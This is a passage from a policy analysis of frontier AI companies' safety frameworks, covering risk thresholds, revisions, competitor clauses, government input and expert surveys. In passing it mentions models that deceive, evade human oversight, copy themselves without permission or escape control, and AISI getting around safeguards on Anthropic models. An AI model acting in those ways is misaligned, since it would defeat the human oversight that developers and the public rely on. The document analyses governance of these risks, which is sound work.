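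Most companies' thresholds are less exact than this. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for numerical measures of danger, and SaferAI gives "meaningful uplift" as typical wording. Suppose two testers both find that a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 3%. One calls the help meaningful because the chance has tripled, while the other disagrees because 97 novices in 100 still fail. More evidence wouldn't settle this, because they agree on the measurement and the phrase doesn't specify how large an increase counts as meaningful.

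Even if they agreed, they would still have to judge whether safeguards that stop 95% of the added attacks are enough. SaferAI found that no company had shown in advance that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk below a stated tolerance. Google DeepMind came closest, with a score of 50%, because it gave reasons for matching particular security levels to particular capabilities.

A company can therefore usually tell whether a model has reached a capability threshold, if it is willing to interpret words such as "meaningful". Outsiders can sometimes do the same when the company publishes enough of its results. But neither can tell whether the remaining risk is intolerable, because the frameworks that SaferAI scored don't set a maximum level of risk to compare it with.

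## Can a company move its own threshold?

A company that signed the Seoul commitments can change its thresholds at any time, as long as it tells the public and explains why. Under the UK government's text, companies' approaches "may evolve" with the science. The text does not require advance notice, outside approval or evidence that a new threshold is as safe as the old one.

A company can also loosen its framework without touching the threshold. Take the developer whose alarm goes off when a model breaks into five of its twenty practice networks. It has four options:

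- It can redefine the threshold by raising five break-ins to twelve.
- It can drop the risk by deciding that hacking no longer belongs in the framework.
- It can change what follows a breach, for example by replacing the promise to delay release with a promise to review the case.
- It can tie its response to competitors by waiving the delay if a rival already sells a model that hacks equally well.

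Outsiders can easily miss a change to the response because the number five stays the same. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that a stated risk tolerance would help people notice weakening by giving them a fixed point of comparison. The study found that some companies' commitments seemed to have weakened without clear justification. It adds that outsiders cannot easily tell weakening from legitimate adaptation without a change log and reasons for the changes.

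### OpenAI's 2025 rewrite

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI replaced its December 2023 framework and reduced the number of risk levels from four to two. The table shows how each version would classify a model before safeguards, based on a single capability.

| What the model can do | 2023 framework | 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Enable anyone, even with no training, to make a known biological weapon | Critical | High |
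| Enable an expert to develop a new but fairly weak biological threat | High | Below High |
| Enable someone with basic training to make a nuclear weapon | High | No level; a subject for research |
| Sway opinion as well as a person who could change a whole country's mind | High | Not covered |
| Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, but not in all software | High | Critical |

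OpenAI clearly loosened its rule for known biological weapons. Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company would have stopped developing a model that still scored critical after safeguards. Under the 2025 text, it can release the same model once it judges that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

That judgement is new. In 2023 OpenAI planned to rerun the same tests with safeguards in place and release the model only if its score fell to medium. Now an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and the company's leadership decides. A critic could check a published score more easily than a decision by leadership, although a good score would not prove that the safeguards could withstand a determined attacker.

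OpenAI made its hacking threshold stricter. The 2023 version of Critical required a model to break "all software projects", which perhaps no model will ever do. The 2025 version requires a model to break many hardened critical systems. The change may have mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI slowed its work partly because it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached Critical. Under the old wording, OpenAI could more easily have argued that Astra fell short.

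OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion drew more attention. Fortune (2025) described it as a move from mandatory testing to voluntary consideration. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company would now track only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and that persuasion did not meet these criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing and pointed to the old Critical level for persuasion, which described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

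In 2023 OpenAI itself called such a model "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states", so it is hard to see how the risk could fail the severity test. The company has a better case that the harm is neither immediate nor impossible to remedy, since propaganda usually works slowly and other people can answer it. OpenAI brought manipulation back in May 2026 by including it in the separate framework it wrote to comply with new laws (OpenAI, 2026).

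### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's best-known promise was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. Version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, still described this public commitment, but Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended it.

Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own protections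 are as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is probably when the public would most want someone to slow down. The promises also don't cover a model that crosses only a weapons threshold, although Anthropic says it will keep or improve its existing protections for such models. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. Its old policy limited the risk from its own models whatever anyone else did, but the risk to society depends on all developers together. If one company paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said more bluntly in an interview quoted by PC Gamer that unilateral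 commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

GovAI's first reaction was "rather negative", though it noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought the company had broken its commitments.

Anthropic followed the Seoul rule on revisions by publishing both the new text and its reasons. It is less clear whether the new policy fits the Seoul promise to hold back any model whose risks a company cannot keep below its thresholds. That promise, which the UK government repeated in its press release, has no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic could answer that a company may take competitors into account when it defines its thresholds, because the commitments allow thresholds based on any relevant risk factor. That is probably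 correct, but the promise would then constrain companies very little.

Anthropic has also moved its threshold for automated research. In March 2025 the threshold had two levels, and the lower one covered a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Version 3.0 kept a single level, at which a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. The company revised the definition again in April and in July 2026, when it specified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic admits in its change log that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The promises to delay depend on the same definition, so each revision also changes when they apply.

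Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the company's thresholds. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. The company may publish a new version of its policy on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework, in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The first covered autonomy, biological threats, cyberattacks and AI research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. The second added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims its developers would not want, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*.

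Google's current framework no longer has a separate category for autonomy, but it covers part of the same danger with an early threshold for models that are good enough at evading oversight to undermine human control. Google has also added manipulation, which OpenAI dropped over the same period, although both companies had access to much the same research.

In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the most rigorous treatment. A sharper definition is easier to apply, but it can leave out cases that a vaguer one would include. The April 2026 version broadened the framework by adding thresholds for lesser harms. It also recommended stronger security for models that cross a misuse threshold, such as background checks and dedicated teams to watch for insider threats. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by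 a GovAI researcher, judges the update an improvement, though the framework still relies on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

xAI's thresholds became harder to check when its June 2026 framework dropped the two numerical limits. Those limits were poor measures of danger, so xAI had good reason to replace them, but with only undescribed risk tiers in their place, an outsider can no longer tell whether a model has failed.

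### When a rival goes first

Several companies now allow a competitor's behaviour to affect how much protection they require. The reasoning relies on marginal risk.

Without safeguards, the hypothetical developer's model from the earlier example would raise the number of successful biological attacks from 0.1 to 0.3 a year. The developer accepts at most one additional successful attack in 100 years, so its safeguards must prevent 95% of the increase. Before it releases the model, a rival releases an equally capable one with no safeguards.

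Attackers now use the rival's model, and successful attacks rise to 0.3 a year whatever the developer does. The developer's own model would add none, even without safeguards. If the developer counts only marginal risk, the share of added successful attacks that its safeguards must stop falls from 95% to zero, even though its limit is still one added attack in 100 years.

Suppose the developer removes its safeguards. Its rival, which is under pressure to add some, can then point to the developer's model and argue just as truthfully that acting alone would save nobody. But if both added good safeguards, successful attacks would fall from about three a decade to little more than one. SaferAI warns that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken collectively in this way.

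OpenAI's version of the clause sets four conditions for relaxing its requirements. OpenAI would confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly announce the change to its requirements, assess that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". The public announcement is valuable, but the other conditions may not prevent much. If "more protective" means more protective than the rival's safeguards, the developer in the example could meet all four conditions with safeguards that stopped only 10% of the added successes.

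Google DeepMind considers other companies' public models when it judges the risk of misuse, but does not list them among its considerations for releasing models that could automate AI research. This distinction makes sense because an attacker needs only one model, while a rival's model escaping control does not prevent Google's from escaping too. However, Google may accept a level of security for model weights that matches what other companies apply to similar models, even for models that automate research. That standard would be easy to meet if security were weak across the industry.

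Anthropic has the most detailed procedure. If the risk from the whole industry is high and the company relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk. People outside the company should therefore learn that the risk is high, but the procedure doesn't limit how high it can be.

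The companies reply that one careful developer cannot reduce the total risk by itself. In the example, this is true once the rival has released its model, and holding back would also deprive honest users of a useful product. The reply is weaker before any rival has acted, because a company may then loosen its promises in response to behaviour it only expects. The reply also depends on the rival's choices being fixed, but the rival may be watching the developer just as closely.

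A promise to stop if everyone else stops could solve the problem, but only if companies could check on each other. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, did so at the same time. Neither offered to go first, and the proposals did not define what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

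### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The index, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts reviewed public documents and survey responses from five of the nine companies. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. The indicators for safety frameworks come from SaferAI's scheme, but the experts chose the grades themselves.

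| Company | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | C- |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- |
| DeepSeek | F |
| Mistral | F |

Only the top five had published a framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud avoided an F partly because they had dedicated safety teams.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic nevertheless received the highest grade, because the grades measure a framework's current quality regardless of whether it used to be stronger.

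The finding fits Anthropic, which replaced a general commitment with narrow, conditional ones, better than it fits Google or OpenAI. Google's current framework still forbids an outside release until the company judges the remaining risk acceptable, but it lets development continue if security is adequate. "Voided" would be too strong for OpenAI, because its 2025 framework still requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The competitor clause makes OpenAI's requirements less dependable but does not remove them.

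The index used evidence up to 3 June 2026, so it missed xAI's new framework and Anthropic's July revision. The reviewers also had to assume that companies' official reports were true. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and a year earlier Fortune had named the institute's president, Max Tegmark, in a report on criticism of OpenAI's competitor clause. None of this makes the finding wrong, since anyone can check it by comparing the old and new policies.

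### Learning or retreat?

Companies attribute their revisions to experience. When Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its policy, it said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings from more than two years of using it.

In October 2024 Anthropic made two changes that loosened its policy on paper, though a company that cared only about safety might have made them. It stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it had come to think that the ability, at the level it had originally chosen, was not dangerous enough to need them. It also began testing every six months instead of every three, because the shorter schedule had left staff too little time to test well or improve their methods.

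One test of a revision is whether the reason for it would still hold if the company had no competitors. Anthropic's reasons in 2024 pass this test. Its reason for ending the general pledge to pause fails, as does OpenAI's reason for its competitor clause. The companies could fairly say they had learned something about their industry, but that does not make a dangerous model safer.

Companies have also tightened their frameworks. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that would substantially help a state weapons programme. Google's earlier thresholds and OpenAI's new definition of Critical hacking are further examples. OpenAI also paid more attention to misaligned models used inside the company. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman considered this much better than before but found the proposed safeguards inadequate.

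A single revision can make a threshold easier to cross in one respect and harder in another. In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covered models that could significantly help a team cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. In May, the company lowered the required damage to something comparable to COVID-19 but raised the required ability, so that a model must now be able to replace a scarce, world-leading specialist. A model that greatly helped a team without replacing the specialist could have crossed the February threshold but would not cross the new one. A model that replaced the specialist, but only for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, would cross only the new threshold. Anthropic wrote in its change log that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern".

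## Did home governments give the promised input?

The United States is the home government of more than half the signatories. It has tested many of their models and drafted guidance on managing the risks, but its announcements and guidance give no example of officials advising a company on where to set a threshold. There is too little evidence to tell whether the other five home governments gave input. The best-documented discussions about thresholds involved Britain, which is not the home government of any signatory.

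British ministers had raised expectations of government input. Parallel Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit* records that, after the summit, they repeated the press release's firmer wording to the House of Commons.

### Four kinds of contact

The word "input" can blur several kinds of contact between a company and a government. Take the developer that built twenty practice networks and set its alarm at five break-ins. It might deal with its country's cybersecurity agency in any of these ways:

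- Before the developer settles on five, an official warns that criminals could do serious damage with a model that breaks into only three, and suggests a lower number.
- The agency publishes a guide that advises all developers to set an alarm in advance and lists what they should consider.
- The agency tests a new model and tells the developer that it broke into eight networks.
- The developer tells the agency that a model has set off the alarm.

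Only the official's warning clearly fits paragraph II, because it concerns where the threshold should lie and comes before the developer has decided. A test measures a model against a threshold that already exists, and notice comes later still. The UK government's text of the commitments also covers these separately, with evaluations by home governments in paragraph I and sharing information with them in paragraph VII. A company that cited government tests of its models as proof of input on its thresholds would be using evidence for paragraph I to claim it had met paragraph II.

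Tests can still affect a threshold indirectly. If the agency finds that a model well below the threshold can already do real damage, a sensible developer will lower the threshold.

The guide is the hardest to classify. A developer that reads it before choosing a number has, in a loose sense, taken its government's input, and paragraph II does not require a private conversation. How much this counts depends on how specific the guide is. A guide that recommended an alarm at three break-ins would influence the threshold more than an official agreeing by phone that five sounded reasonable, but a guide that only recommended choosing a number would leave the choice of number to the developer.

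### American testing agreements

On 29 August 2024, three months after the Seoul summit, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. It would also do research with the companies on how to evaluate capabilities and reduce risks. It planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on how to make their models safer.

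NIST's announcement does not mention thresholds. Feedback on a model might be that its filters miss dangerous requests in some languages, which is useful but doesn't address how much danger the company should accept. The joint research could have come closer to providing input on thresholds, because officials and a company who agree on how to test for a capability may well also discuss which result should cause alarm.

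Home governments had time to give input before Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, less than two months after the agreement, and before OpenAI replaced its framework the following April. This is not evidence that they gave any.

The institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later widened this work. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that built on earlier partnerships. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that it could measure what the models could do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from across the government can take part.

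Few organisations are better placed than CAISI to tell a company that its threshold is too high. CAISI has tested models from competing developers, and it can draw on officials who know which attackers are active and what they lack. According to the announcement, the aims are to share information, encourage voluntary improvements to products, and understand AI capabilities and international competition. The announcement also makes CAISI the industry's main government contact for developing best practice. That work could include advice on thresholds, although NIST does not mention any. If an official gave such advice in a classified meeting, outsiders would be unlikely to hear about it.

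### American guidance on misuse

NIST's guidance dealt with thresholds more directly. In July 2024, NIST published a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which covers general-purpose models that people could use to cause serious harm. The draft advised each developer to identify a level of misuse risk "which the organization considers unacceptable".

Under the draft, a developer first lists the ways someone might misuse a planned model, noting who would do it, what they would want to achieve and which of the model's abilities would help them. For each case, it estimates how much harm would result and how often people might try. It then sets a risk threshold for each case, taking into account how far the model would cut the cost of an attack, let more people carry it out, or increase its scale. The developer should weigh the model's benefits against these risks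 and keep the thresholds up to date. If the danger from a stolen model would exceed the thresholds, the developer should adjust or halt development until it has dealt with the problem.

A company that followed this advice would probably set a better-reasoned threshold, but NIST left the hardest choice, how much risk is acceptable, to "the organization".

The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (January 2025) drops the first draft's advice to identify an unacceptable level of risk. It instead advises developers to match the capabilities they expect to suitable safeguards, while considering "organizational risk tolerances". It also suggests that they document how they chose their safeguards and why those safeguards are adequate, rather than documenting their thresholds as the first draft had suggested.

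This change brought the guidance closer to the capability thresholds that companies were already using, so the companies may have influenced the government as much as it influenced them. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* asked for a recommendation that companies determine unacceptable risk levels before they measure the risk. A company that measures first can choose a limit that its model already meets.

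The second draft also lists what government agencies can do about misuse: study sensitive risks in classified settings, enforce the law, spread information, help develop assessment methods and support independent evaluators. The list does not include advising companies on how much risk to accept. Yet the draft acknowledges that developers may lack the expertise to assess chemical and biological risks, partly because people who have the relevant information guard it closely. This lack of expertise is one of the best reasons for a company to ask its government about a threshold.

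Timing limited the influence of both drafts. The Seoul frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025, but NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) invited comments on the second draft until 15 March. A company that met the February deadline could have used only draft guidance.

The thresholds give a rough indication of whether companies followed the guidance. Both drafts recommend comparing a model with the tools attackers already have, including other AI models. Microsoft's and Amazon's thresholds do this, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind chose fixed baselines, which suggests that the guidance had little effect on this choice. Even where a company's choice matches the guidance, the company may have reached the same view independently.

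### What companies promised to tell governments

Several companies mention governments in their frameworks, but mostly as recipients of information. METR's December 2025 comparison quotes what each of the twelve frameworks says about accountability, including the following promises:

| Company | What it promised | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To "notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" | If a model needs stronger protections than level 2 |
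| Google DeepMind | To "aim to share information with appropriate government authorities" | If a model reaches a threshold and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, and sharing would help to make AI safe |
| xAI | That it "may notify and cooperate with relevant law enforcement agencies" | If it learns of an imminent threat of serious harm and decides that notice is warranted |
| Cohere | To document its work as part of its accountability to "relevant government agencies", among others | No particular event |

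Only Anthropic's clause ties notice directly to a threshold, and it is also the only one that names a country. Under Google's clause, a model could cross a threshold without the company telling any government, as long as its safeguards were good enough. xAI's clause is not tied to any threshold, since an imminent attack might involve a model that had passed every test.

G42 has also promised to share information with the government of the United Arab Emirates. In each case, the company gives information to the state. The agency that receives it can prepare for an attack or ask the company difficult questions, and it may have views on the next version of the framework, but by then the company has already set the threshold.

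In the same passages quoted by METR, Amazon, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and OpenAI do not mention governments. Some do describe taking advice from others. Meta involves outside experts in its risk assessments "where appropriate", and OpenAI's internal safety group may ask for independent opinions on the evidence it receives. Elsewhere in its policy, Magic promised to develop its tests for dangerous capabilities with input from experts. Anthropic also said it would consult outside experts when assessing capabilities and safeguards. Nearly all of this advice concerns how to judge a model rather than where to set the threshold.

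METR selected extracts from the frameworks, so a company may have credited a government in a passage METR left out. SaferAI scored the full frameworks and found almost no sign that companies had sought outside guidance on how much risk to accept. This makes it less likely that the extracts omit an acknowledgement of government input, although SaferAI would not necessarily have given marks for advice on a capability threshold.

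The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' trade body, describes a preliminary consensus among its members. It recommends that a framework give the reasons for its thresholds and disclose, "as appropriate", how the company received input from outside experts or others, "such as home governments". Because of thequalification "as appropriate", which the brief repeats from the Seoul text, a member could follow the recommendation without disclosing any such input.

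### Canada, France, South Korea, the UAE and China

Companies in the other five countries had published much less for a government to advise on. Only G42 had a capability threshold, and France's Mistral and China's Z.ai had no framework. An official could have helped either company with an unpublished draft, but no published framework would show it.

Canada's Cohere and South Korea's Naver published frameworks. Officials might have commented on Cohere's list of risks or Naver's rules for withholding an unsafe system, but the passages METR quotes describe only who decides inside each company. Cohere's chief scientist has the final word on whether a product is ready for customers, and at Naver the board or its risk management committee does.

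A board oversees G42's framework and can propose changes to it. Its members are two executives responsible for AI ethics and safety, the head of technology risk and the company's chief lawyer. No government official sits on the board, but its members could easily have consulted one.

It is unknown whether the five governments gave input. A ministry may have recorded its advice in its own files or in a language that few outside readers know, and a company may have left that advice out of a short public document.

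### The conference in San Francisco

The clearest record of officials and companies discussing thresholds comes from Britain. The UK government's *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit* (2024) announced a conference in San Francisco on 21 and 22 November 2024 to help companies carry out their Seoul commitments. Britain's AISI organised it with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The government invited suggestions for discussion, including ways to set risk thresholds.

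It took more than one request to get information about who would attend the conference. In *Response: Frontier AI Safety Framework Conference* (2024), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), said the main audience was staff at the signatory companies who were working on the commitments, followed by researchers. DSIT withheld individual names as personal data and said it intended to send only a few people from AISI.

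The requester asked the next day for the names of the organisations, and DSIT named more than 40 in *Response: Participation in the conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024). They included METR, RAND, several universities and industry critics such as the AI Now Institute. Three were American government bodies: the US AI Safety Institute, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

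These invitations are the best evidence that officials from a home government had a chance to comment on companies' draft thresholds. But they don't prove that any official attended, and DSIT described the guests as researchers it had chosen for their work on the subject. A US nuclear regulator, for example, could have usefully explained how her agency sets limits without giving the US government's view of any company's threshold.

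The list contains no government body from Canada, France, South Korea, the UAE or China. It does include the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The EU AI Office was invited, but the European Union is not Mistral's home government because the Seoul definition refers to the government of a country.

AISI's call for submissions shows that thresholds were on the agenda. Companies could present full or partial draft frameworks for feedback. Participants were to consider how companies defined thresholds at the time, how to check that a threshold was adequate, and whether thresholds should depend on capabilities alone. AISI also asked what opportunities outsiders had to help develop frameworks.

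AISI planned to publish lightly edited proceedings, including most of the submissions. These would be a good place to look for an official's comments on a company's draft. AISI has updated its conference page since changing its name in February 2025, but the page still describes the proceedings as planned.

General advice did appear before Paris, but only days before the deadline. On 5 February 2025, *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) summarised what companies, governments and researchers thought about how to write an effective framework. Most companies could use the paper only for later revisions.

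The same was true of a discussion at the Paris summit. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) describes a meeting it convened with AISI on thresholds. Google DeepMind and Meta took part alongside people with long experience of setting risk limits in the nuclear and aviation industries.

### A trusted actor, but not a home government

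Any advice that a British official gave a company at these meetings would be input from a trusted actor, but not from its home government. Good advice is equally useful from either, but AISI could not speak for American voters, and a company that took its advice would still have to decide whether consulting Washington was appropriate.

Google is the only possible exception. On the weaker reading, Britain counts as its home government because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. In that case, two British parliamentary answers are the closest thing to official confirmation of the promised input.

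In June 2025 an MP asked whether the technology secretary would hold discussions with Google about its compliance with the Seoul commitments. The minister Feryal Clark replied that AISI had "ongoing discussions" with all major developers, including Google DeepMind, about implementing their safety frameworks (Parallel Parliament, *Google: Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). She also welcomed Google's latest framework for its attention to deceptive AI. According to Parallel Parliament, Clark gave the same answer when asked for the government's assessment of Google's compliance over its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The answer contained no assessment.

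Talks about implementing a framework could include where its thresholds should lie, but they could equally be about how to run the tests. Clark's answers do not make clear which, and neither question she was asked was about this.

Later parliamentary answers suggest that Britain's contacts with companies concentrated on safeguards. In January 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that AISI worked with leading companies to understand AI capabilities and "advise on technical mitigations" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence: Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2026). He also said that DSIT does not set thresholds for dangers that belong to other departments. The Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence manage the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including by defining thresholds for harm.

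This division of work makes detailed advice on thresholds less likely. AISI, which talks to the companies, belongs to a department that does not set weapons thresholds. The departments responsible for those thresholds do other work, though they may pass their views to AISI, which supports them with research. Narayan did not say whether they had done so, or whether they had settled on any thresholds.

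Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: Safety* (2026) reports that AISI had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, and Narayan again described its role with companies as assessing safeguards and suggesting improvements. A House of Lords exchange that June, reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*, showed how far this role is from setting a threshold. A peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their launch, and that Anthropic had released Fable 5 anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models and said the government had advised companies about the risks.

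If the peer was right, AISI gave Anthropic the kind of information a good tester should provide. But the system was voluntary, so it was still up to Anthropic to judge whether the remaining danger was tolerable.

### What silence can show

The table gives the evidence for each kind of contact. "Unknown" means that the British records and the company frameworks METR quotes do not show whether the contact took place.

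| Government | Advice on a company's threshold | General guidance | Testing of models | Notice or other information from companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Undocumented, though officials were invited to the 2024 conference | Documented, in two drafts | Documented, with agreements covering five companies | Partial: a firm promise from Anthropic, weaker ones from Google DeepMind and xAI |
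| United Arab Emirates | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Partial: a promise from G42 |
| Canada | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Partial: a general reference by Cohere |
| France, South Korea and China | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| United Kingdom, as a trusted actor | Partial: a conference and talks about frameworks | Documented, since 2023 | Documented, for more than 30 models | Unknown |

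The significance of the gap in the American row depends on how likely a company would be to mention its government's advice. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% estimate that officials advised a certain company on its threshold. The company's silence should lower that estimate to about 17% if companies that received such advice would disclose it 80% of the time, but only to about 44% if they would disclose it 20% of the time.

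There are good reasons to expect companies to disclose government input. A government's involvement would make a threshold look more legitimate. xAI credited the biosecurity group that helped with its test questions, and both the companies and the US government have publicised their testing agreements. A company can also say that it took advice without revealing the advice itself.

Governments may be more reluctant than companies to disclose such input. Advice about weapons could rest on secret intelligence, and an agency might not want the public to think it had approved a company's threshold. When an MP asked which companies had given AISI early access to their models, the government replied that it does not give "a running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It would probably be no more open about private conversations on thresholds.

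The silence is fairly good evidence that American officials did not routinely review companies' thresholds, since a regular process involving several large companies would be hard to keep quiet. It is much weaker evidence against an occasional conversation between an official and a company's safety team.

A company's silence about government input also doesn't prove that it broke paragraph II, because "as appropriate" allowed it to leave its government out. Silence is harder to reconcile with the promise of disclosure in paragraph VIII, since a company that had received no official advice could have said so in a sentence.

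## Have governments since set thresholds of their own?

By December 2026, no government had published a level at which severe risks from the most capable AI models become intolerable. Several had set numerical cutoffs for which models a law covers, and California and New York had defined in law how much harm counts as catastrophic. The US government had made one company withdraw two models, but under export controls rather than an announced limit on risk. Companies still decided how high a probability of catastrophe to accept.

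### What ministers promised in Seoul

On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies made their pledge, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed to the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) at the AI Seoul Summit. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals to consider before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

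The ministers gave two examples of what could make a model's risks severe. A model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. It might also "evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people, getting around its safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission. On oversight, they counted how a model tends to behave as well as what it can do.

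To turn either example into a capability threshold, somebody would have had to decide how much help is meaningful, which many company frameworks also leave undecided. The ministers gave no example for cyberattacks, although most companies with safety frameworks cover them. A group of Western and Chinese scientists had been more definite two months earlier. One of their five "red lines" was against AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks on their own and cause serious financial losses.

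The ministers' promise was also weak. They "plan to collaborate", with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration". A country could meet those terms by attending a few meetings, without proposing anything. The UK government used firmer language in its press release, saying that countries were agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds.

### The OECD asks the experts

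The most substantial follow-up came from the OECD, which opened a *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* on 26 July 2024, citing the promises made in Seoul. The OECD asked, among other things, how governments or companies could choose specific thresholds and what should happen to systems that exceed them. It extended the deadline from 10 September to 1 October, and 45 people took part.

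A larger survey ran alongside it, reported in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025). Of the 379 experts invited, 166 rated their agreement with up to 98 statements, from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Five of the statements concerned who should set thresholds.

| Who should set thresholds? | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
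| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Of the survey's 98 statements, leaving thresholds to companies alone had the least support. The experts also disliked having companies set thresholds first and governments take over later, which is roughly what many people hoped the Seoul commitments would lead to. Their main worry seems to have been conflicts of interest. The statement that such conflicts can influence how thresholds are set scored 1.54, second only to the 1.56 for making thresholds verifiable by outsiders.

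The experts were much less sure what should happen when a threshold is exceeded. They were evenly divided, with an average score of exactly zero, on whether exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule such as a ban on release. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to the unreliability of current risk estimates. Respondents from the private sector were also less supportive of notifying an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold, with an average score of 0.5 compared with 1.33 for everyone else.

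The survey is at most weak evidence. Most of the invitations went to the OECD's network of experts, only 116 people finished the questionnaire, and it didn't directly ask whether thresholds were a good idea. Panels may have scored well partly because supporting the idea of a panel commits people to very little. A panel of companies, officials and campaigners would still need a way to make decisions when its members disagreed.

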